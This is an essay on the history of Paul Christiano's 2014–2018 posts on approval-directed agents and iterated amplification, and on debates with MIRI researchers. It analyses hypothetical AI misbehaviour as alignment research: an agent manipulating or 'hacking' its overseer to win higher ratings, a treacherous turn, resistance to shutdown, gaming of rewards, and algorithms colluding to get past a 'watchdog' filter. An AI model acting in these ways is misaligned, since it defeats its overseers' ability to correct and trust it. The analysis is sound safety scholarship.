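# Paul Christiano's blog essays on approval-directed agents and iterated amplification, 2014–2018

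## The author, the readers and the places where the posts appeared

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building powerful AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Between 2014 and 2018 he worked out an approach to this problem in dozens of informal blog posts. He began by proposing approval-directed agents, which take whichever action a human supervisor would rate highest after careful thought. By 2018 he had developed this approach into iterated amplification, a training scheme in which a person uses many copies of a weak AI system to help train a slightly stronger one, then repeats the process.

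Some of the closest readers of these posts worked at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that in those years focused mainly on the mathematical theory of ideal agents. They disagreed with Christiano about how people would build advanced AI and which research should come first. Much of the argument took place in public comment threads, so we can examine in some detail whether the posts persuaded anyone, and how.

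Christiano came to the subject from theoretical computer science. Stafforini (2014), in *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, described him as a Berkeley graduate student and MIRI research associate with a mathematics degree from MIT. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) places him in Berkeley's Theory of Computing Group. He finished his doctorate in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, according to Daniel Filan, who later interviewed him for the podcast AXRP.

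Christiano's tie to MIRI makes it harder to judge how persuasive his posts were. He already had people willing to listen to him, and some of the attention the posts received would probably have come however he wrote them.

### What the readers believed

A MIRI-adjacent reader is a MIRI researcher or associate, or a regular contributor to the forums where people discussed MIRI's work. Christiano himself met this definition. Patrick LaVictoire, who wrote *Welcome new contributors*, the welcome post for MIRI's research forum, recalled that many of the forum's early users came from a closed email group on decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose) or had written related posts on LessWrong, a group blog.

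These readers mostly thought of advanced AI as a goal-directed agent: a system that chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to bring about. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace this picture to the 2000s, when researchers began to model AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. In symbols, such an agent takes the action *a* with the largest value of

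Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is the score the agent's goal assigns to that outcome. A more intelligent agent has better estimates of P and searches over more actions. Nothing in the formula makes U any better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general version of this point the orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal.

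A small mistake in U could therefore do great harm. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts the Earth into a paperclip factory. Burden and colleagues explain that asking for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown would not fix the problem, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. It can always raise the probability of success a little by counting again, so it has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment.

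Nor could the makers rely on switching the machine off. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to the goal, since each of these helps it to reach whatever it is after. One might try to write a willingness to shut down into the goal itself. Burden and colleagues summarise an analysis by Nate Soares of MIRI and others, which considers how much value a system should place on letting someone press its off switch:

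- If the value is too low, the system resists.
- If it is too high, the system tries to make its supervisors press the switch.
- If the designers set the value so that the system is indifferent, it has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the gamble turns out less than superbly.

The missing property is corrigibility, a system's disposition to help its overseers stay informed, in charge and able to correct it.

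If one accepts all this, the case for doing theory first is fairly strong. Engineers normally learn by building something, watching it fail and fixing it, and that method works badly on a machine that outthinks its makers and resists being fixed. In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), the institute called caution essential in developing any system that could exceed human general intelligence. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) quotes LaVictoire's welcome post to set out the resulting programme. The institute wanted to work immediately on "the foundations of goal systems and architectures" that would hold up even in a machine better than its developers at general problem-solving and able to modify itself or build successors. The agent-foundations approach is to solve the basic problems about reasoning, decision and goals before anyone builds advanced AI.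 The posts listed on the new forum included Benya Fallenstein's "An implementation of modal UDT" (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a theory of rational choice) and "Utility indifference and infinite improbability drives". Of the eight listed titles, only LaVictoire's "Modeling goal stability in machine learning" mentioned machine learning.

The weakest part of the argument is probably its first assumption, that advanced AI systems would maximise a utility function. Burden and colleagues point out that humans are the most generally intelligent species we know of and do not obviously maximise one, so general intelligence does not seem to require it. Whether advanced AI systems would do so was an open question, which Christiano's 2014 essay addressed. He had defended the standard view himself. When he announced the essay, he said there were good reasons to expect goal-oriented behaviour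 and added, "I've been on that side of a lot of arguments."

### From "AI control" to "alignment"

Christiano's alternative centred on the overseer, the person (or person with AI assistants) whose judgment the system is built to follow. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, reports his everyday example of a phone that interrupts its owner during a call to announce a calendar event. The phone has never done anything similar and cannot tell whether it did well, so it sends a record of the decision to a human evaluator, who asks the owner how he felt about it and reports back. It needs this feedback only on decisions where an answer would greatly reduce uncertainty. The problem is harder when the phone understands the consequences of interruptions better than the evaluator does. Christiano said evaluators would then have to "enlist the help of more AI systems", which is why the definition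 of an overseer allows for assistants.

Christiano called the whole subject "AI control" at the time. He used the phrase "AI control problem" in a post from April 2012, although he later credited his usage to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, from November 2016, Christiano (2016) used the three words for increasingly specific problems. Safety was the broadest, control meant getting AI systems to attempt the right thing, and value alignment meant building systems that share human preferences.

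The following year Christiano began using the word "alignment" instead of "control", after Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to "control" in an email discussion and suggested the replacement. In April 2018 he defined an AI system as aligned with an operator when it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. By this definition, a system that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its operator likes them is still aligned. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the posts, complained that people at MIRI had been using the word for a wider set of problems, including how to work out what humans ought to value. Christiano replied that nearly all of MIRI's work fitted the narrower meaning. In the exchanges of 2018, two people could therefore agree that "alignment" was urgent but have different problems in mind.

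### Where the posts appeared

Christiano had been writing about these questions for some time on a personal blog called Ordinary Ideas. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), published there on 21 April 2012, he tried to specify a precise goal for an AI system by describing a procedure for finding out what is good. He introduced it as an inadequate solution, claiming only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

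"Approval-directed agents" appeared on 1 December 2014 on Medium, a general blogging platform. Christiano described the choice of site as an experiment. Medium let readers attach comments to single sentences, which suited criticism of the writing and of small points. He asked for big-picture discussion to stay under his announcement, which is now on the Alignment Forum, so readers' responses are split between the two sites. Long exchanges were also harder to follow on Medium, and one correspondent later grumbled that it did not display discussion threads as a tree.

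Christiano soon brought the early essays together in *Recent AI safety work*, a short post on Ordinary Ideas that he copied to LessWrong. One possible next step he listed was to ask whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could predictably produce safe AI if it could produce human-level AI at all. He called this condition highly improbable, which may surprise readers who know his later work on aligning scaled-up neural networks.

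A few months later, on 18 March 2015, MIRI publicly launched its own venue, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which it said had been running privately for several months. A separate site was useful because academics whom MIRI's associates had sent to LessWrong wondered why people there were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory. MIRI highlighted eight articles at the launch, including Christiano's "Stable self-improvement as a research problem", which addressed one of the institute's central topics.

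The Medium blog, AI Control, kept growing with support from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology. According to Kumar, the recommended amount was $50,000, for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". In his proposal, Christiano sought a middle way between having a person make every decision, which is safe but expensive, and letting a system pursue a goal unsupervised. The system would do what a human operator would have done if involved. He noted that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that some matters might be too complex for an unaided operator to judge.

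A copy of the blog also appeared on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles where Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, also wrote about alignment. Christiano listed 41 posts there on a page titled *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* and described them as "speculations". The Alignment Forum's version of the page shows a last edit on 2 February 2016, fourteen months after "Approval-directed agents". If he had written all 41 posts in that time, he would have averaged about three a month, but his pace was a little slower because the list includes at least one older piece. Several titles suggest that he was debating his own ideas, such as "Against mimicry" and "Mimicry and meeting halfway", or "The steering problem" and its sequel, "The state of the steering problem".

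The blog later became AI Alignment, which people often call by its address, ai-alignment.com. The date of the change is uncertain. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists the post of 19 November 2016 under the new name, but Stafforini may have used the name current when he made the entry, and Christiano dated his own change of terminology to 2017.

In 2018 the discussion moved to LessWrong and its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, which replaced MIRI's forum. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the site, a trial version opened on 10 July 2018 and the official launch followed on 29 October. Christiano began republishing a selection of his essays on the AI Alignment Forum in November. In his *Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification* he recommended the selection to readers who wanted something more structured than the blog.

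The main essays and exchanges appear below in chronological order. For two of them, the best available date is that of the Arbital list's last edit. The dates for other people's contributions come from LessWrong's topic page on *Iterated Amplification*.

| Date | Essay or exchange | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2014 | "Approval-directed agents" | Christiano |
| By 2 February 2016 | "Humans consulting HCH" | Christiano |
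| By 2 February 2016 | "Act based agents" | Christiano |
| 2016 | "Prosaic AI alignment" | Christiano |
| 2016–2017 | Posts developing amplification, one problem at a time | Christiano |
| 2018 | Prize for arguments that the approach is doomed | Christiano, with entries from readers |
| 7 April 2018 | "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" | Christiano |
| 19 May 2018 | "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal" | Yudkowsky |
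| 1 July 2018 | "Paul's research agenda FAQ" | A LessWrong user, zhukeepa |
| November 2018 | Start of the Iterated Amplification sequence | Christiano |
| 30 November 2018 | "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" (LessWrong copy) | Ajeya Cotra |

### Engagement, adoption and agreement

"Persuaded" can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different. A reader engages with the proposal by answering it at length, adopts it by using its problems or terms in their own work, and agrees with it by saying that a belief has moved towards it.

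Praise on its own is weak evidence for any of these, because a reader can welcome a new idea, find faults throughout it and keep the same expectations about AI. One early commenter on "Approval-directed agents" called it a really interesting proposal and a promising direction, but said in the same note that most of their sentence-level comments on Medium were more critical.

Engaging with a proposal takes hours, so it is decent evidence that a reader thought the proposal worth taking seriously, though prize money can also motivate people to engage. It is poor evidence of anything more, since people write at length against proposals they reject, and a very long reply may well come from the least convinced reader.

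Adoption is harder to fake, because researchers who adopt an idea base their own work on it. For example, MIRI's machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016), credits Christiano with the point that alignment techniques have to scale with intelligence. Otherwise, a large gap opens between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. The agenda's test for proposed solutions is based on this point. But a MIRI researcher could accept the test and still believe that Christiano's own proposals would fail it. Christiano in turn took the word "alignment" from a member of MIRI's staff without adopting the institute's research programme.

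Evidence of agreement has to identify a belief and the direction in which it changed. Christiano gave an example in *Recent AI safety work*. He reported that after writing down the steering problem, he had become much more optimistic that someone would soon solve versions of it, mostly because his formulation had left out the hardest parts of AI safety. He hoped that this might eventually lead others to revise their understanding as well. Few readers write such statements about their own views, and those who change their minds without saying so leave no record, so a count of these statements will be too low. Critical replies are not undercounted in the same way, because critics publish their objections.

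Even when a reader explicitly changed their mind, the essays may not have been the cause. Over the same years, neural networks learned to play Atari games at human level and beat a world champion at Go. Burden and colleagues credit the rise of deep learning with turning the field towards experiment after a largely theoretical period. News of these advances could have led a MIRI-adjacent reader to take machine learning more seriously in 2018 than in 2014. A reader citing a particular argument from the essays would be better evidence of their influence.

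## Approval-directed agents: the 2014 essay, its listed objections and its later corrections

In "Approval-directed agents", published on 1 December 2014, Christiano asked whether a machine could be useful without pursuing goals of its own. Most people working on AI safety at the time were trying to work out how to give a powerful machine agreeable goals. Soon afterwards, in a round-up titled *Recent AI safety work*, he called his own line of reasoning "very promising".

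Arbital's copy of *Approval directed agents* lacks the notes that Christiano later added to the essay. The version he republished in November 2018 includes them, so readers can see which claims he had given up by then.

### Hugh and Arthur

The essay has two characters, a human called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every available action if Hugh considered it at length. He then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is the overseer. If R(*a*) is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give to action *a*, Arthur takes the action with the largest value of

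Σ P(R(*a*) = *r*) × *r*,

where the sum runs over the possible ratings *r*. The formula for a goal-directed agent has much the same shape, but there the score U attaches to outcomes, and the agent is free to take any action at all that leads to a high-scoring one. Arthur has no score for outcomes. Consequences affect his choice only through Hugh's opinion of them.

Under this arrangement, Arthur acts only when an action looks good both to him and to Hugh, so his decisions are only as good as those of the weaker judge of the two. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, whereas a goal-directed program plays moves that are actually good, including some its owner would never understand.

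Christiano's first answer to why Hugh would not simply play the game himself was that Hugh does not normally rate anything. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say in a hypothetical review, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and "spend his actual time relaxing on the beach". The hypothetical Hugh can also take far longer to decide than the real Hugh could, and can use powerful computers, assistants and hindsight.

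Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions. In chess, he might judge the program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than its finished move. Christiano argued that if Arthur makes billions of small choices a second and each reflects careful thought by Hugh, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Finally, Arthur can advise Hugh on how to oversee a stronger successor, or Arthur can oversee the successor himself. Christiano later built amplification on this idea.

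The claim that the system can be much smarter than Hugh is in slight tension with the limit on its decisions. The two are compatible if the limit applies to each small decision and the intelligence comes from combining them. But the combined system may then make choices too subtle for Hugh to follow, which Christiano acknowledged and called "a feature, not a bug". This is useful, but it also means that Hugh has approved the parts of a plan without being able to check the whole plan.

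### What Christiano claimed for the design

The first advantage is that Hugh can start out fairly ordinary. Christiano thought that indirect normativity, the approach of his 2012 post, covered the most credible proposals for giving a powerful agent its goals. But an overseer who judges outcomes must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Judging an action is much easier, so one can begin with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve both together, provided that the early overseers can recognise good improvements and approve of them.

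He explained the difference better about a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital. Suppose an AI system has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who reflected for long enough could discover which one. To guide the system, however, the overseer only needs to work out which box is *more likely* to hold the diamond, given the system's evidence and the time it has to think. This requires the overseer to have all the information the system has, but no more than that.

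The second advantage is that the designers lock in very little. A goal-directed system may never correct a wrong goal, a bad decision theory or a bad attitude to infinite quantities. An approval-directed system can change its own reasoning, and even its overseer, whenever the current overseer would approve of the change. Whether it stays approval-directed is therefore up to Hugh. Christiano accepted that the overseer would change, since Arthur should want Hugh to become wiser, but he expected Hugh's values to persist.

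Third, he expected mistakes to be mild. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would become lackadaisical too, and Hugh would soon notice. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem. Christiano wrote only that the approval-directed agent "probably" would not be actively malicious, and the example does not establish much more than that. It covers random carelessness, which is an easy case. A consistent error in Hugh's ratings, such as always overrating plans that come with a confident explanation, would push every decision in the same direction, and Hugh might be especially unlikely to notice it.

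### The bridge

The design depends heavily on how Hugh uses his scale, and Christiano gave an example in which a sensible-looking rule goes wrong. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Crossing is best if the bridge is sound, and waiting is best if it is not, so the expected ratings are:

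- crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- waiting: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur crosses, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to avoid a delay. He does this even though he has predicted Hugh accurately, because Hugh's ratings show only which action is best, not how much worse the other one is.

Christiano suggested two remedies. Hugh can rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or Hugh can make the size of the ratings reflect what is at stake, with a very bad rating for wrongly crossing and a small penalty for excessive caution. He gave no figures for the second remedy, but suppose Hugh rates a needless wait at a sound bridge 0.995 instead of 0. Crossing still scores 0.99, while waiting now scores

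0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.995,

and Arthur waits. The margin is fairly thin. If *p* is the chance of collapse, waiting wins only when the penalty for needless caution is smaller than *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.0101 here. A penalty of 0.005 is small enough, but with a penalty of 0.02 Arthur would drive onto the bridge.

Hugh therefore has to weigh a collapse against a delay, the kind of comparison usually built into a utility function. In this design, Hugh makes these comparisons himself, one decision at a time, and can revise them. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and said this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities Arthur was considering.

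How would anyone get "Hugh's approval" into a program in the first place? Christiano went through three cases, each assuming a black box that does the difficult work:

- If the box can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language, the programmer asks it what Hugh would answer after a few hours' thought, for every action in turn.
- If it understands only exact mathematical statements, the programmer has to define Hugh's reflection as an algorithm. Christiano had attempted such definitions and was "pretty hesitant" about them.
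- If it can only generalise from labelled examples, Hugh enters ratings for some actions and Arthur predicts the rest. Christiano felt less comfortable here and would not have wanted to use this version when the stakes were high.

The last case is the closest to modern machine learning, and most of the later argument concerned it.

### The objections in the essay

Christiano said it would be sloppy to finish without a sample of the pitfalls. He had three main concerns, which he made his priorities for further research:

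- **Usefulness.** Can an approval-directed agent do as much as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer? He was "cautiously optimistic".
- **Definition.** Can examples alone define approval, or does the agent need to share a vocabulary with its programmers first? He was again cautiously optimistic.
- **Hidden goals.** Can anyone build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it? He considered this probably the most important question and guessed that the answer would be "it depends on how AI plays out".

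These statements show where he was least sure, but it is hard to hold him to them because "cautiously optimistic" could mean a probability of 55% or 90%.

Christiano separately discussed three other problems that worried him less. One was that thinking for a very long time about a hypothetical question might change the overseer, who might stop caring about the real world or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. He admitted that this problem was particularly severe for his own 2012 proposal on indirect normativity. He thought it much less severe for approval-direction, where the question can be limited to what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

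Another objection concerned deception. If Hugh accidentally specified the wrong overseer, that overseer would have reason to approve only of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the bug and fix it. Bostrom calls this pattern, in which a system behaves well until it no longer needs to, the treacherous turn. Christiano did not think it was a big problem, because a botched description of Hugh would probably not describe another mind as capable as Hugh. He listed exceptions, which he thought were mostly obscure. Someone else might enter false ratings, Arthur might come to believe that he was in a simulation whose owner wanted to influence him, or the simplest explanation of Hugh's ratings might be a program that imitated them to influence Arthur.

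Finally, Arthur might fail to learn what Hugh approves of. Christiano doubted that this would be a serious problem, because even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him. He thought an agent with a crude misunderstanding would be inert.

Christiano lists the objections candidly, but his replies are not equally strong. He is right that a few hours at a desk are easier to predict than a thousand years of contemplation. His argument about deception depends on how a learning system would go wrong, and he had no evidence about that. The last exception he allowed has held up better than his reassurance. The researcher Issa Rice later collected doubts about the whole approach in *Possibility of act-based agents* and sorted them into two kinds. One is that the best way to predict an overseer may involve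 creating goal-directed processes inside the agent, which eventually overpower it.

### Is approval just another goal?

Rice's other kind of doubt is more basic. Arthur scores every action and takes the highest-scoring one. A reader of the 2018 version asked whether the whole point had been to avoid this sort of goal-direction. If Arthur is maximising approval, he seems to have a motive to trick Hugh into approving.

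Readers raised objections as soon as the essay came out, in the threads Christiano had set aside for broader comments. One LessWrong commenter said the idea had great potential, but asked whether "Alfred" would show the imagined Hugh whatever produced the highest rating, even by hypnosis or brainwashing. Another accused Christiano of moving all the complexity into the difference between an outcome and an action. This reader argued that nobody could decide whether to approve of "walk over there" without knowing if the next step was to release a nanovirus. Christiano replied that he intended to move the complexity, because the AI system would then have to predict which actions Hugh would approve of.

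The early replies on MIRI's forum were friendlier. One reader noted that an overseer could set the ratings so that the agent behaved like an oracle, which only answers questions, or like a tool. The reader also suggested that Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, who had both written about such systems, might have good feedback.

The most searching exchange, on LessWrong, was about Christiano's claim that Arthur, unlike AIXI, would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgments. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its future reward. A commenter asked whether the claim was too strong, because Arthur looked like an AIXI that maximises only its next reward, and such an agent would still seize the rating terminal if it could do so in one move.

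Christiano thought his description was basically fair, "though I might be misunderstanding or just wrong". He argued that an action can affect its rating either by being better or worse, or by changing the person who rates it. A reward maximiser benefits from both effects, while Arthur counts only the first. Suppose action X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6, taking X yields a rating of 0.7. A reward maximiser compares 0.7 with 0.6 and takes X. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same state, which are 0.5 and 0.6 before X's influence or 0.7 and 0.8 after it, and takes Y either way. This requires Hugh to be able to rate actions that Arthur never took.

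The commenter pressed further. What if Arthur could show Hugh an argument that took over his mind? Christiano reduced the question to two actions, doing nothing and hacking Hugh, with a rating for each from Hugh in his normal state and from Hugh after the hack. He left the ratings as unknowns, but some numbers make his answer easier to follow:

| Action | Rating from normal Hugh | Rating from hacked Hugh |
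|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hack Hugh | 0 | 1 |

A one-step reward maximiser compares 0.9 with 1 and hacks. Arthur applies a single probability *q* that Hugh is hacked when he gives his ratings. Doing nothing then scores 0.9 × (1 − *q*) and hacking scores *q*, so Arthur hacks only if *q* is above about 0.47. (Christiano's comment has the two probabilities the wrong way round in the formula, but his conclusion requires this version.)

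But *q* depends on what Arthur expects himself to do. Leaving Hugh alone scores higher if Arthur expects to do that, but if he expects to hack Hugh, hacking scores higher and the prediction comes true. Christiano admitted that it was hard to know which would happen. He put more weight on two other protections: restricting Arthur to actions too small to contain a whole takeover, and asking how Hugh would rate an action if it did *not* happen. The second protection handles this example well because a hypothetical hack leaves Hugh's mind intact.

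This part of the idea has lasted. In his 2026 reassessment, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes describes it as letting the current, not-yet-brainwashed human evaluate the plan to brainwash him. David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed a related training method, MONA, with Filan (2025). MONA optimises actions short-sightedly to satisfy a human's sense of whether they are generally good, to prevent a system from gaming its reward over several steps.

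None of this protects Arthur from Hugh's honest mistakes. If Hugh overrates an action because he does not understand it, an agent looking for the highest rating may well find that action. Christiano proposed applying approval-direction to Arthur's internal calculations as well, so that Arthur would perform each one because Hugh would approve of performing it. Hugh would not approve of a search for actions that fool him, so Arthur would never run one.

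One worry about this reply is that it leads to an infinite regress, because working out whether Hugh would approve also requires calculations. Christiano's answer, which seems right, was that every program eventually reaches steps that it executes only because they come next in the code. This is also true of goal-directed programs, and nobody concludes that they therefore have no goals.

A more serious difficulty is that Hugh can misjudge a calculation just as he can misjudge an action. The LessWrong commenter who worried about hypnosis made this point in 2014, and a reader of the republished essay said in 2018 that internal approval would only move the errors one level down. Christiano replied to the 2014 commenter that trouble arises only if a goal-directed level lies *beneath* the lowest approval-directed one. This explains why no part of Arthur would search for Hugh's errors, but Arthur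 might still find them by accident. Small steps may well be easier to judge than finished plans, but a long chain of reasonable steps can still end badly.

The reply also depends on somebody being able to divide Arthur's thinking into steps for Hugh to rate. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote V(*a*) for how good the operator would consider action *a* on reflection, and distinguished two ways of organising an approval-directed system. In the first, the system makes every internal decision so as to increase V(*a*) for the action it finally produces. In the second, each internal decision *i* has its own function V*ᵢ*, which ranks the possible choices at that step. The internal-approval reply needs the second design. Christiano preferred it "to the extent that it can be implemented", but warned that a system with only crude substitutes for the V*ᵢ* might in practice just be maximising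 V(*a*).

That is roughly what one would expect from a neural network, because training adjusts its inner workings by calculating backwards from how good the output was, and nobody rates the intermediate steps. Christiano said he was not very troubled even by this arrangement, because an error of reasoning within a single action would seldom have time to cause irreversible harm. He did offer a possible counterexample, in which somebody extorts the system's memory-management unit into forgetting a critical fact.

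The objection is therefore partly right. Unlike an ordinary reward maximiser, Arthur gains nothing by changing the person who rates him. But he is still searching for a high score, and the protection against his finding Hugh's mistakes is convincing only if Hugh can inspect his reasoning. Christiano told the LessWrong commenter that his largest worry was similar. He thought approval-directed behaviour might not emerge from approval-directed parts as reliably as goal-directed behaviour emerges from goal-directed parts.

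### Two claims he withdrew

In the 2014 essay, Christiano wrote that some approaches to AI "probably can't yield approval-directed agents". His example was a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps those whose behaviour looks intelligent. Data on approval would be scarce, and the designers would have no control over the agent's internal workings. An agent that earned high ratings in tests might also behave differently elsewhere, much as humans do not reliably maximise reproduction even though evolution selected them for it. He considered such a search worrying under any approach to safety but, fortunately, unlikely.

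He later added a note at the top of that section saying he no longer agreed with its conclusions. He now thought one could probably build approval-directed agents using powerful black-box search or stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments. His main priority had become to handle this setting or to understand exactly what prevented it. He hoped to publish the work by the end of 2016, so he must have written the note before then. In a second note, beside the three ways of defining approval, he said he now believed he could target systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent. Of the three, the closest match was learning from examples, which he had been least comfortable with.

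He left the old paragraphs in place, so readers can compare them with the correction. The notes refer readers to his ongoing work for his reasons and do not identify which of the three difficulties had turned out to be manageable.

The change also weakened the essay's answer to the charge that Arthur would exploit Hugh's errors. That answer was internal approval-direction, which is hardest to apply to the systems Christiano had now decided to target. In the 2018 discussion, a reply that is very probably Christiano's described internal approval as "not really relevant for prosaic AGI", meaning advanced AI built by scaling up known methods. According to the same reply, Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the actions. By then the defence against exploitation depended mainly on strengthening the overseer.

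Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* includes the other withdrawal. In that post Christiano described a version of the design that he said people could "literally write today", using two learning algorithms, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system simply takes it.
2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
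3. If B does challenge, a human operator examines the proposal with help from other approval-directed agents.
4. The operator scores A at +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B at +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate. The system discards the action and asks A for another.

Because A cannot tell which of its proposals the operator will see, it does best by always proposing actions that would pass a review. The operator's assistants work the same way, except that B can challenge everything they do.

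A sufficiently clever A might find a proposal that damages the operator's judgment as soon as she reads it. An earlier version of the scheme had a safeguard against this, which Christiano called a "watchdog", in which a slightly less intelligent algorithm, C, filtered everything from A and B before the operator read it. He removed the watchdog because he no longer believed that it reliably helped. A and B might implicitly communicate with C, in which case C's lower intelligence would guarantee nothing and B might as well do the filtering. He added that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come."

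This is the better of the two corrections. He named the safeguard, explained how it would fail and told readers to lower their confidence in the rest of the scheme. He also acknowledged that making the scheme work would probably require changes so radical that the result would have nothing in common with the original. The operator needs explanations she can check, and it is much easier to train a system to fly a drone than to train one to explain why a particular motor command was right.

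### Rational agency and the argument with Yudkowsky

By the end of 2015 Christiano was using approval-direction to question MIRI's research priorities. In *Abstract approval-direction* he considered the view that, without a theory of rational agency, nobody can describe what they want a machine to do. An approval-directed system does not commit its designers to a decision theory, a representation of values or a set of prior beliefs. If the current best theory recommends something repugnant, the operator will disapprove of acting on it. He wrote that it was therefore "not clear" why designers needed a better theory of rational agency.

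Christiano applied the same reasoning to corrigibility. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that considers disassembling its user's brain to improve its model of what the user wants. Christiano remarked that it does not take a genius to predict that the user will disapprove. Likewise, a system strongly instructed to turn off will do so if the user would rate shutting down highly, even if it believes that it could serve the user better by staying on. He conceded that the system behaves cautiously by deferring to a human, so its designers learn little about how a reasoner should doubt itself.

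He also addressed the likely objection that approval-direction only hides the hard problems, either inside the agent or in the definition of V. He accepted that "the user" and "reflection" were hard to define and that the optimiser might be nearly as difficult to build safely as the whole system. But he thought these problems called for different research from MIRI's. Some people expected a theory of rational agency to suggest algorithms that were both powerful and easy to analyse, but he called that a "long shot". In the same post he reported that some safety researchers saw one of the problems he had raised as a deal-breaker, namely that an action could distort the operator's judgment merely by being on the screen.

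Arbital's *Act based agents* extends the idea to a wider family of designs that serve short-term preferences about actions. Besides approval-directed agents, the family includes systems that imitate what the user would tell them to do and systems that learn the user's narrow preferences about what to do next. Christiano credited the name "act-based" to Yudkowsky.

Christiano made his strongest claim about robustness in this post, arguing that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. He pictured the correct interpretation of human preferences as lying in a huge crater of good-enough ones. A system that lands anywhere in the crater would ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulation, which would eventually lead it to the correct interpretation.

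Yudkowsky disagreed, and Christiano recorded the objection in a comment on the Arbital copy of the post. Yudkowsky's concern was that a system that predicts people might conclude that humans approve of whatever maximises expected utility. It would fill in the details with its own notions of utility, probability and decision, which would differ from the human ones, and might then predict approval for an action that kills everyone. "I'm not impressed by this objection," Christiano wrote. He argued that the prediction would be objectively, even comically, bad, and that the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice this. He allowed that it might look comical only because humans are good at predicting humans, and said that his points did not fully capture his position.

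Ryan Carey then added a comment that strengthens Yudkowsky's case. He agreed that actions near the good-enough ones might be fine if a system draws its actions from the range of things people actually do, but warned that a system that *optimises* searches for extremes, where it is likely to meet unforeseen cases with catastrophic results. Suppose a predictor badly overrates one action in a million. A system that picks typical actions will rarely choose an overrated one. If it instead compares ten million actions and takes the highest score, around ten of them will be overrated, and it will quite probably choose one of those. The crater does not answer Carey's point, because it describes what most wrong interpretations would recommend in ordinary situations.

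In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano tried to identify what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Yudkowsky had listed problems that would arise when a powerful system carried out an instruction such as "paint all the cars pink". On the act-based view, the system treats the instruction as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, and most of the listed problems are further considerations that would affect the user's judgment. Christiano wanted the system to learn, for example, that people reject plans with huge side effects. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to solve such problems themselves, to make sure they were actually solved.

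Christiano argued that solutions built in by hand had a poor record compared with learned ones, and that future researchers would have better learning systems for any problems he postponed. He proposed that he and his critic at least agree that it was an empirical question which problems would be hard for a machine to learn, even though each thought the other had the answer wrong.

Yudkowsky did not dispute that, but he doubted that anyone could settle the matter in time. If simple systems misbehaved, Christiano could say that greater predictive power would fix them, and Yudkowsky was not sure the world would last until then. If they behaved well, Yudkowsky could say that the tests were too similar to the training examples to cover the case that mattered. He also thought they differed over how likely people were to "die like squirrels" if they relied on a system they did not understand in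 the abstract. He was not against trying both approaches in parallel. His reply clearly engaged with Christiano's argument, but he did not report changing any of his own beliefs.

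## From HCH to iterated amplification: one problem per post, 2016–2017

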